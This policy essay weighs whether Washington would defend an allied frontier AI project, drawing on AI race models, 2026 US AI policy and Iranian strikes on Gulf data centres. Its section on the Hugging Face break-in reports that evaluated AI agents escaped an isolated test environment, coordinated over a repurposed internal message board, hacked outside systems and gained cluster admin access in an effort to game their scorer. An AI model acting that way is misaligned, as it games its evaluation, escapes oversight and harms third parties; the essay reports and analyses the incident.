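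They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Supporters of racing think the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, model this view with payoffs of 3 each if both sides hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a side that races alone, which leaves the other with 0. They reply that supporters of racing underestimate the dangers and may overestimate the benefit of winning, since the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. They also argue that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too.

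Using Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other will do so with probability p, where

10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

Washington therefore needs only about 11 per cent confidence that Beijing will hold back. An ally with its own frontier project would raise that requirement. Suppose that restraint is worthwhile only if both Beijing and the ally hold back, and that each does so independently with probability q. The condition becomes 10q² > 2q² + (1 − q²), so q must be more than 1/3. Washington would need that much confidence in each of them, which is three times what it needed in Beijing before.

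This three-way version is an extrapolation, and it probably exaggerates the problem, because Washington has far more influence over an ally than over China, mainly through the ally's need for American chips. The extra difficulty also doesn't justify letting China attack. Katzke and Futerman want states to agree on restraint and verify it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophes that a race could cause. If China bombed a European lab while American and Chinese labs carried on, Washington and Beijing would not trust each other any more than before.

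### Would an allied lab be more careful?

Abecassis and colleagues hope that the multinational project in their Oxford blueprint would be more cautious than the existing labs. It might be, since several governments would supervise it and it would not have to please shareholders. But Leicht's version would be under political pressure to catch up quickly.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some reason to worry about a latecomer. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. With four teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 2 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.25. The weaker team's carelessness does little harm in the model because that team seldom wins and only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real lab can have a serious accident without being in the lead.

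*To regulate or not* (2019) presents another race model, in which a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless team, which then wins. The number of labs would therefore matter less to Washington than whether the new one was willing to take risks that the others refused.

An allied lab could also improve safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the argument that researchers learn how to control advanced AI mostly by studying advanced AI. Supporters of racing use this argument to defend faster progress, but it is also a reason to give more researchers access to frontier models. European scientists with their own model could study it without depending on an American company.

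A strike might make the remaining labs less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, makes it harder for competitors to cooperate on safety research, and could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. An attack would probably strengthen all three effects, since the surviving labs would want to hide their work, even from outside evaluators, and finish before they became the next target.

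In the inequality R + d(V + X) > E, fear of another competitor lowers V, the project's value to the United States. The reaction of the surviving labs raises X, the harm done when it is a rival that destroys the project. If fear lowers V by 3 and the labs' reaction raises X by 3, the two effects cancel out and the safety argument does not change Washington's decision. The safety argument favours standing aside only if the ally's project is more dangerous than the rush its destruction would set off among the surviving labs. That is hard to believe of a project well behind the frontier, but easier to believe of one that has begun to automate its own research.

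### Preventing superintelligence instead of building it

Some writers fear superintelligence whoever builds it, so they want American allies to stay out of the race altogether. They think middle powers, countries too weak to win the race alone, should join together to prevent anyone from finishing it. Forethought also advised against building frontier AI, but mainly because catching up would be difficult.

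Most allies are already making what has been called the "Vassal's Wager." They side with a superpower and hope it will still respect their independence if AI gives it overwhelming power. They are also betting that the superpower can keep its AI under control, and they have little or no influence over either outcome. An independent project would end this dependence but also make the race more dangerous.

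The proposed alternative is a binding treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and limit imports of their AI services. If a country pursued dangerous AI research, the penalties would grow from tighter export controls to sanctions and eventually complete economic isolation. Members would apply the penalties together so that none faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

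The population requirement would be hard to meet. The European Union, Canada and Australia, the first members of Leicht's Moonshot, have about 6 per cent of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large countries to join them. The treaty's supporters also concede that economic pressure may fail once a superpower believes total victory is close.

A treaty of this kind would complicate American protection in two ways. China could use the treaty's doctrine of self-defence, which was designed for American allies, to justify attacking an ally's frontier project. The treaty would also threaten the United States itself, since American labs are the closest to the capabilities it is meant to prevent. Washington might well prefer an ally that builds its own AI to one that organises sanctions against everyone else's AI.

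### Which dangers moved Washington in 2026?

Officials who talk about AI safety may mean preventing misuse, in which a person directs a model to do harm, such as hacking a bank. Or they may mean preventing loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something nobody told it to. The race models are mostly about loss of control, while American policy in 2026 responded mostly to misuse.

Anthropic's Mythos changed the debate that spring because it could find and exploit software flaws well enough to alarm officials. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described a growing number of federal agencies and officials who shared safety concerns the administration had once dismissed. Kevin Hassett, the president's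 chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines.

The administration then retreated. On 21 May President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the order he signed on 2 June gives the government 30 days of early access to new models under a voluntary scheme, down from 90 days in a leaked draft.

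Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June order and a memorandum on military AI four days later as a real change of direction, and attributes it partly to evidence of rogue behaviour by AI models. The memorandum does require testing military AI for reliability. But the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports a narrower reading. It directs officials to select models for attention by measuring their "advanced cyber capabilities", and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. A model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The export controls that followed in June also concerned software vulnerabilities.

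### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July an accident tested whether Washington also feared losing control of AI. OpenAI was giving several models a very difficult hacking exam, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had turned an internal file-sharing system into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the exam's answers without solving the problems properly, but expected the automated scorer to notice. They attacked Hugging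 Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were guarding against. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the exam tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on an apparently impossible task, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

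OpenAI took about a week to discover what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

That delay matters for any ally that asks the United States to respond to sabotage. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so an allied lab that found an intruder in its systems could not assume China was responsible. Washington could reasonably want to rule out the lab's own AI before threatening anyone, and a government that preferred to do nothing could prolong the investigation.

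### How the government responded

The accident did not persuade the president to slow American companies down. When reporters asked about new controls a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump replied, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. He added that whoever won with AI would win overall. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to an account on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI "kill switch" bill within days.

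In early August officials showed companies the testing framework the June order had called for. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they did not let anyone photograph the document, and that it contained no process for reporting incidents publicly. The framework also exempted open-weight models, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering whether to include them. OpenAI did more to slow down. According to the Center for AI Safety, it delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability and said it was slowing research.

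By late September the president was willing to put his name to a safety agreement. On the 29th OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document promising "four layers of controls and auditing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He also vowed that day not to "stifle" the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the accord was only a start.

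Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Its audits could make each lab somewhat safer, but a lab would gain as much as before from going faster, so the race does not slow down in Gan's model. Trump's statements therefore changed more than his priorities did. He cancelled a voluntary scheme in May and celebrated a voluntary pledge in September, but he was not prepared to give up speed for safety either time.

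On this evidence, fear of an unsafe race would probably be too weak to decide whether the United States protected an ally. Fear of cyber misuse has prompted the government to act much faster, but it is a reason to help the ally. An American official worried about hackers would want to test the ally's model, secure its data centres and keep Chinese intelligence out of them.

### Could Washington cite safety and be believed?

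If China crippled a European cluster and the White House said it had always considered the project unsafe, European governments would ask which American lab had ever had to meet the same standard. They could point out that American labs were further ahead, and so closer to the dangers the White House was describing.

The American claim could be hypocritical and still true, because a fourth reckless lab can be dangerous even if the first three are reckless too. American officials can also test many American models before release, and they might sincerely trust labs that cooperate with them more than one that answers to seven other governments. But that would be a reason to ask the ally for similar access before a crisis began, perhaps as a condition of protection.

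Whether anyone believed the complaint would therefore depend largely on its timing. Other allies might see Washington's inaction as consistent if it had raised specific dangers for a year, offered to help fix them and accepted the same limits at home, but they would take it for an excuse if Washington first mentioned safety after the attack. Gan's model also suggests that removing one lab would achieve little. In the model, when a single lab slows to the pace that would be best for all, its competitors slow only part of the way, so most of the danger remains.

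An accident at the ally's lab could make the argument far more persuasive, at least to Americans. If European AI agents had broken into an American hospital a month before China's attack, a president could tell voters that the project was a proven danger and that no American should die for it. Europeans would be harder to convince, because the agents that escaped in July 2026 belonged to an American company and, according to Axios, had also hacked a German wiki.

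## What did the United States do when data centres in partner countries were attacked in 2026?

No rival has yet attacked an ally's frontier AI project. The nearest case is Iran's attack on American data centres in two partner countries in March 2026. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise the next day, its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another strike landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it.

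The strikes damaged buildings, cut off power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. AWS divides its Emirati operation into three zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running, but the attack knocked out two of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The strikes disrupted banks, payment companies and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, and Amazon waived its charges in the Emirati region for all of March, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

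Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had hit the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. The American military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, but Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that nobody has established whether the strikes interrupted that use. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew what the buildings were running. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology shares, use up air-defence missiles and disrupt ordinary people's lives. It does not list fear of superintelligence as a motive. Iran attacked the data centres to apply pressure in a war about other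 things, which is the kind of attack that Mueller thought possible in a war over Taiwan.

The threats then grew more specific. On 11 March a news outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates. On 31 March the Guards named 18 companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42. The Guards told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces by 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day and threatened to destroy one American company for every assassination, TechCentral.ie reports. They claimed that American technology and AI companies were the main element in designing and tracking targets, according to Business Today (2026).

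### What Washington said and did

The White House replied the same day through an unnamed official, who told Reuters that the American military "is and was prepared to curtail any attacks by Iran" and cited a 90 per cent drop in Iranian missile and drone attacks (ThePrint, *US ready to thwart Iran attacks after IRGC threats to American firms*, 2026). The official was describing air defence and bombing already under way, and offered data centres no extra protection and named no penalty for hitting one. A day later, an Iranian strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain again (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026).

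The public record contains no American threat or strike that Washington presented as a response to the attacks on data centres. American forces kept bombing Iran, but they had started before the first drone reached an Amazon data centre, so outsiders cannot tell whether the United States chose any later target in response.

In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published in March, Emily Harding urged the government to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. She proposed keeping the list of companies vague but answering the first attack with "decisive force". Her proposal supports the view that Washington had no policy on the matter, since she probably would not have asked for this if it were already policy. It would cover only assets owned by American companies, so it would not protect an allied government's own AI lab.

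The United States had come closer to such a promise with Qatar. In October 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that treats an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to American security. That wording is broad enough to cover a data centre, but the order did not apply to the March strikes, which hit the Emirates and Bahrain.

American diplomacy dealt with the war as a whole. A ceasefire took hold in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a framework to end the war. According to Vujanovic's *US and Iran sign deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the framework covers sanctions relief, nuclear limits and a $300 billion reconstruction fund. A week later Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised in Kuwait that American dealings with Iran would not undermine the security of America's Gulf allies (Al-Monitor's *Rubio says U.S. won't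 do anything that would undermine Gulf security* (2026)). Data centres could benefit from that assurance, but it was not specific to them.

The fighting resumed in July. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guards said they had destroyed the core of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. It adds that AWS's public status page did not confirm the claim. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Says It Downed US Drone and Attacked an Air Base* (2026) reports that at the end of August Iran said it had attacked an air base in the Emirates with drones.

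### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran also threatened a site much more closely tied to frontier AI. On 3 April a Guards general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video that showed OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi and promised its "complete and utter annihilation" if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the five-gigawatt campus that Trump and the Emirati government announced in May 2025, and should cost more than $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American chips. The Next Web describes OpenAI as overseeing the training and running of models there, which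 makes the site more like a frontier project than an ordinary cloud region is.

No part of Stargate UAE was operating when Iran made the threat. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated on 23 November, still lists the site's current capacity as zero. It projects 200 megawatts in December, with the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips, and the full gigawatt at the start of 2028. But the newest satellite image used for those dates is from November 2025, before the war. Epoch thinks G42 probably owns the chips. If so, Stargate UAE is only partly a hosted project, and an attack would destroy Emirati property that an American company was relying on.

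Iran threatened the campus to deter the United States from bombing Iranian power plants. The Emirates would have lost the buildings but had no control over the American decision. This was Snyder's entrapment in reverse, since the patron's war endangered the partner. It's impossible to say whether the threat worked, because the ceasefire followed within days. There is no report that Iran has hit the campus since, even after the United States struck the unfinished nuclear plant in July.

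### Chips for the Emirates, and a new building plan

After the attacks, the clearest benefit the United States gave the Emirates was easier access to technology. The Commerce Department's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July, lets the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without individual licences and makes it easier for the Emirati armed forces to buy some military equipment. The department's reasons include the Emirates' "key role" in the American operation against Iran. *US 'rewards' UAE with expanded AI access after role in war* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, calls the rule a reward for taking part in the war, and the department's wording makes that hard to deny. But the department also cites trade, investment and the AI agreement of May 2025, so Washington might have loosened the rules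 without a war.

An export rule does not commit anyone to defend the chips once they arrive, but this rule is meant to make more of the buyers American. Two AI companies based in the Emirates have licence-free access, but they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. Washington was offering a partner more compute in exchange for closer American control, much as CNAS had recommended.

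The Emirates has taken on much of the physical protection itself. A September Reuters report in The Straits Times describes a plan to replace the single large campus with a network of data centres across the country. The redesign includes interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment and perhaps underground sites, with the most sensitive military data inside mountains. The first phase will go ahead at its current site, near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has repeatedly had reason to attack. G42 said work was progressing as planned. No report indicates that Washington has promised to pay for or operate the new defences.

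Building data centres underground may add less delay than supporters of MAIM assume. Larry Hall, who sells converted bunkers in Kansas, told Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, that an underground data centre costs about twice as much to build as one above ground and takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. *Superintelligence Strategy* had put the delay at three to five times the normal construction time. Hall has a financial interest in bunkers, and neither estimate comes from a finished gigawatt site.

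State-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus despite the threat from Iran, after taking steps to protect their staff, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In November OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

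### How much carries over to an ally's own project?

The case is weak evidence of whether the United States would go to war over an allied lab, because it was already at war with Iran when the data centres were attacked. Shooting down one more drone added almost nothing to the risk of escalation (E in the inequality), and Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer American bombing with. Defending a European lab against China, by contrast, could start a war between nuclear powers.

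The strikes on the data centres are also a poor test of deterrence. A threat to punish works by holding some punishment in reserve, and the United States had killed Iran's leader the day before. In peacetime, China would have far more to lose than Iran did by provoking Washington. The cases would be more alike if a war over Taiwan had begun, because the United States might already be using most of its non-nuclear force against China, and a threat about data centres would then add little.

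American ownership did not protect the Amazon sites and was part of what made them attractive targets. Working closely with the American military could likewise make an independent lab a target without keeping it safe. RUSI points out that attackers cannot reliably tell which data centres handle military work, and that a site that does can become a lawful target under certain conditions. An ally that ran its air defences on its frontier model to tie Washington to the project would give the rival a stronger legal argument for bombing it.

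Almost everything the attacks showed about the physical weakness of data centres also applies to China, since it has better weapons than Iran. A drone that destroys the cooling equipment can shut down the whole building. If air defences stop 90 per cent of incoming drones, independently of one another, and a rival sends ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An analyst quoted by The Next Web put the price of a drone at $5,000, so ten would cost $50,000. Real defences may do better, especially in a country farther from the rival than the Emirates is from Iran, but the attacker can also send more drones.

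Recovery was also slow. Harding called the damage to Amazon's sites moderate, yet AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September, more than six months after the first strikes. In estimates for MAIM, Delaney had considered whether China would strike hard enough to delay American AI by that long. Later attacks and a continuing war probably lengthened the repairs, so a single strike in peacetime might do less. However, a strike might hurt a new allied lab more than it hurt Amazon, because Amazon could advise customers to move their work to other countries, while a lab with only a few large clusters would have nowhere comparable to go.

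The attacks did not drive the Emirates away from the United States, even though they resulted from an American decision to go to war. RFE/RL's *UAE Seeks To Ease Tensions With Iran While Deepening Military Ties* describes the Emirates as strengthening military ties with Washington and Israel while keeping channels open to Tehran. This is mild evidence against the worst fears about damage to America's reputation. But the Emirates has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and it received both chips and general military support. A NATO member that received neither after an attack might react very differently.

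### Could AI sites abroad create new defence commitments?

If the United States comes to depend on foreign data centres, it may have to defend them even if it never promised to. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, August 2026), the first paper from a project funded by Google's charitable arm, compares these sites with Taiwan's chip factories, on which American industry relies. It warns that if training clusters that are slow and expensive to replace became concentrated abroad, the United States could end up with "additional U.S. security commitments to defend those assets". Host governments could also use the dependence as leverage in other disputes.

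Brookings presents this as a possibility and doubts that AI compute will ever be as concentrated as chipmaking in Taiwan. Stargate UAE is still far below that level. Its first 200 megawatts would hold about 1.5 per cent of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. The full gigawatt would hold about 12 per cent, but its share of the world's compute would be smaller by 2028 because other countries are building too. Spreading the campus across the Emirates would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but American companies would still depend on the same host government.

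The July rule makes the problem more likely because it sends more chips to a country that Iran can attack. Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings and air defences can reliably stop a long campaign by cheap drones, and an agreement with the host cannot guarantee the site's safety. Washington might then face pressure to station its own forces nearby or to threaten the attacker.

This interest would give the United States much less reason to protect an independent allied lab. If American companies did not train their models there, its destruction would leave American AI largely intact, and the ally would have to rely on whatever protection its treaty provided.

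## What could Washington do between full protection and standing aside?

Most American defence treaties let Washington choose how to respond to an attack. If China threatened an ally's independent AI project, the option that would commit Washington least is to say nothing. Silence avoids any immediate risk of war and suits officials who would be happy to see the project fail, but it puts America's reputation at risk if an attack follows. The ally would probably take silence as disapproval, particularly after the events of June 2026, and China might take it as permission.

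A private warning to Beijing goes slightly further. It lets the rival back down without embarrassment, but Washington can back down just as easily, so the rival may not believe it. President Obama told President Putin in person in September 2016 to stop interfering in the American election, but leaks of stolen emails continued the next month. A private warning reassures an ally only if the ally knows about it, and an ally that knows can leak it, turning it into something like a public promise.

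Washington could also help the ally defend itself by sharing intelligence and searching its networks for intruders. It did this for Albania, a NATO member, after Iranian hackers disrupted Albanian government systems in 2022, sending military cyber specialists and imposing sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but decided against it. An ally whose AI lab was sabotaged in this way could probably hope for a similar response. Even if Washington disliked the project, it would gain from keeping the model's weights away from China. But it would give up some of the American companies' commercial lead, and perhaps reveal how it tracks Chinese hackers. The ally would welcome the specialists but might suspect them of studying its model. China would have little reason to call this a provocation, since its hackers and American defenders already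 work against each other every day.

A public guarantee would be a much bigger step. The president could announce that the United States would treat an attack on the project as an attack on the ally's territory. This would strengthen American credibility with every ally, but Washington would lose some leverage over the project and much of its freedom to stay out of a war. The ally would feel safer and might build faster. China would be more cautious if it believed the promise, but it might also decide that the project now belonged to the American side, or attack before the guarantee took effect.

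If deterrence failed and China attacked the project, Washington could retaliate with sanctions, tighter chip controls, sabotage of a Chinese cluster or a military strike. Any of these might discourage another attack, but none would restore the project, and the stronger ones could start a war. China would probably see sabotage of a similar cluster as a limited response and a missile strike as the start of a larger conflict. The ally might not want retaliation, because China could then fire missiles at the ally's remaining data centres.

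### Making an attack fail, or making it costly

A rival may hold back because it expects its attack to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or because it fears the response, which they call deterrence by punishment. Air defences and cyber specialists deter by denial, while a public guarantee deters mainly by punishment.

A patron that dislikes the project may choose denial even though it seems to have good reason to prefer punishment, since good defences help the project succeed. Denial carries less risk of escalation, because searching an ally's network for Chinese hackers doesn't require an attack on China. Washington can also choose what to defend, and could protect the weights from thieves but not the building from missiles. And it can stop helping whenever it likes. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine for about a week to pressure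 the government in Kyiv. A public guarantee would be harder to suspend briefly, because nobody would fully believe it afterwards.

Complete denial would be very difficult. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, points out that attackers could use space systems, computer networks and supply chains as well as missiles. They could also spread propaganda to stir up opposition to data centres and the power and water projects that serve them. The Moonshot would be especially vulnerable to such propaganda, since Leicht already expects voters to turn against AI. Air defences would be no use against it, and an American campaign to persuade French villagers to accept a data centre might well increase the opposition.

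Denial can work even if the missiles get through, provided the attacker gains little from the damage. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* estimates that physical sabotage would delay a state's AI by roughly one to five years, and suggests that the state could nationalise its surviving compute to offset the loss. An ally would have little compute left to nationalise, but the United States has plenty. If Washington promised to lend chips to the ally's project after an attack, China would gain less time by attacking, and American forces would not have to fire at China.

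The president may have some legal power to lend compute to a foreign lab. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that the Defense Production Act might let the government pool several companies' compute for its own defence purposes. Lending that compute abroad would stretch the argument, and American companies would object to handing scarce chips to a competitor.

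### What Washington could ask for in return

Under conditional protection, Washington would give the ally this kind of help in exchange for a say over the project. Zelikow and colleagues cite President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace initiative as a precedent. It offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses, and a new international agency provided both the help and the monitoring. They think a version for AI is worth considering but do not endorse one.

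Security standards would be the easiest condition to agree on, because both sides want to keep Chinese spies out. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI labs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had reached the third, which should stop most criminal gangs, and that only the top two would protect against a determined state. Those two levels could require intrusive background checks, windowless offices and a ban on personal devices, and Belfield expects them to hurt recruitment. That would be a serious problem for a project that had to hire thousands of people away from American labs.

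Inspections are more awkward because American inspectors would see the project's training methods and might pass them on to American companies. They might also recognise some of those methods from the American labs where the project's staff used to work. Britain's AI Security Institute could carry out the safety tests instead. It has tested frontier models jointly with its American counterpart, and Britain is not one of the Moonshot's likely first members.

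Washington might also ask to use the finished model and to borrow some of the project's compute in an emergency. The ally would give up little, and the United States would gain a backup for its own labs. The ally would find it much harder to accept a demand for a copy of the weights, because it would be handing its most valuable asset to a government that has an interest in pleasing the project's American competitors.

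The ally would resist a cap on capability most of all. Leicht argues that a project short of the frontier isn't worth pursuing, so a requirement to stay six months behind American labs would defeat its purpose. A ban on particular uses would do less damage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about building enforceable rules into AI chips, considers a guarantee that a state will not develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. In theory, this would remove those other states' reason to attack while leaving the state that gave the guarantee most of the benefits of AI.

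But in the long term, verifying the guarantee would require monitoring the state's whole research system. The guarantee would also cover only technologies foreseeable today. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, a rival that had trusted the guarantee might be too far behind to catch up. China would therefore have more reason to trust a ban on the intelligence recursion, which would stop the gap from opening so quickly. Washington could hardly demand that ban from an ally while American labs went on automating their own research.

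### Three proposals for working together

A joint project would include many of these conditions from the start. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies, modelled partly on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries shared the costs. Allies would contribute money, researchers, electricity and their part of the chip supply chain. In return, they could use the finished model remotely, or perhaps run copies at their own secure sites.

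Under Belfield's plan, the clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Washington would make the main decisions after informing or consulting the allies, who could complain or leave. The plan includes no promise to defend AI sites in allied countries and hardly needs one. It avoids the problem of extended deterrence because anyone who bombed the clusters would be bombing American soil. The allies' investment would be safer, but they would have no frontier training clusters of their own if Washington cut them off again.

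Zelikow and colleagues propose a narrower partnership to study how enemies might use advanced AI and to develop countermeasures. It would grow out of cooperation between the British and American AI safety institutes, and even close intelligence partners such as Canada and Australia would not join automatically. Members would share expertise and highly sensitive research. A larger group of countries that supply AI hardware could include China. The partnership is meant to defend members against hostile AI. They predict that companies will want governments to defend their data centres, but their proposal doesn't commit Washington to defending an ally's data centres or AI projects.

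The compute coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend is the loosest of the three and would need no formal organisation. Allies that met shared security standards could get quicker approval for cross-border investments, recognition of one another's safety tests, and preferential access to chips. The proposal describes data centres as tempting military targets and recommends spreading them across allied territory, a mild form of denial. It contains no promise of defence either, so an ally that wanted one would have to negotiate it separately.

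### A bargain over the Moonshot

Suppose the European Union, Canada and Australia have bought half of the Moonshot's chips when China demands that they stop. They ask Washington for help, and it offers to keep selling them chips, defend their networks, lend them compute after an attack, and declare that a strike on the project would count as an attack on the host country.

In return, the coalition accepts American security standards and British safety tests, and lets the US government use its models. It keeps the weights and the largest clusters in countries that have defence treaties with the United States, which rules out Ireland and Austria. It stops threatening to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines, and gives Washington a veto over training runs intended to automate AI research. Belfield describes a possible mechanism in which the chips would not start a run until every party approved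 it with a cryptographic signature.

Washington might accept because the conditions would make the project more valuable to it. In the earlier example of deniable sabotage, R was 3, d was 0.5, X was 5 and E was 4, so R + d(V + X) is greater than E only if V is above −3. Washington had valued the project at −8. If the bargain raised V to −2, R + d(V + X) would be 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, and protection would be worthwhile. A written promise would also raise R, because breaking it would do more damage to America's reputation.

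The ally has to compare a safer project under supervision with a riskier one that it fully controls. Let p be the project's chance of survival without American protection, and s the value of the supervised project as a share of what an independent one would be worth. The ally should accept if

(p + d)s > p

If p is 0.3 and d is 0.5, s must be more than 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent. The coalition could therefore give up more than half of the project's value and still be better off.

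Britain made a comparable bargain in 1962, when it agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its nuclear submarines. Britain assigned the missiles to NATO but kept the right to use them independently if its "supreme national interests" were at stake. France rejected a similar offer and built its own missiles. A clause like Britain's might let the coalition ignore the American veto in an emergency, although Washington would want a say over what counted as an emergency.

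### How the bargain could fail

The first danger for the ally is losing the control it was paying for. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* compares AI to combat aircraft, where a country that buys planes it cannot design or build remains dependent on a supplier that can cut it off. An American veto would bring back some of the dependence that the Moonshot is meant to end.

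An American government that disliked the project could do it a lot of harm just by negotiating slowly. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht expects the project's price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. If the coalition waited for a deal before starting, a year of talks would add about $200 billion, or 40 per cent of the original budget.

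Washington might also take the concessions and break its promise later. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, but the United States denied them access to the bomb afterwards. President Roosevelt had promised Churchill that cooperation would continue. Many members of Congress did not know of the promise when they passed a law in 1946 that ended the cooperation. Britain did not test its own bomb until 1952.

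If there is a 40 per cent chance that Washington fails to provide the promised protection, the project's chance of survival under the bargain falls to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, and s must now exceed 50 per cent. The coalition could lower this risk by making its concessions in stages. It could also sell Washington a stake in the project, which the United States, like any other member, would forfeit if it withdrew early. But even a $50 billion stake would be small compared with the cost of a war with China.

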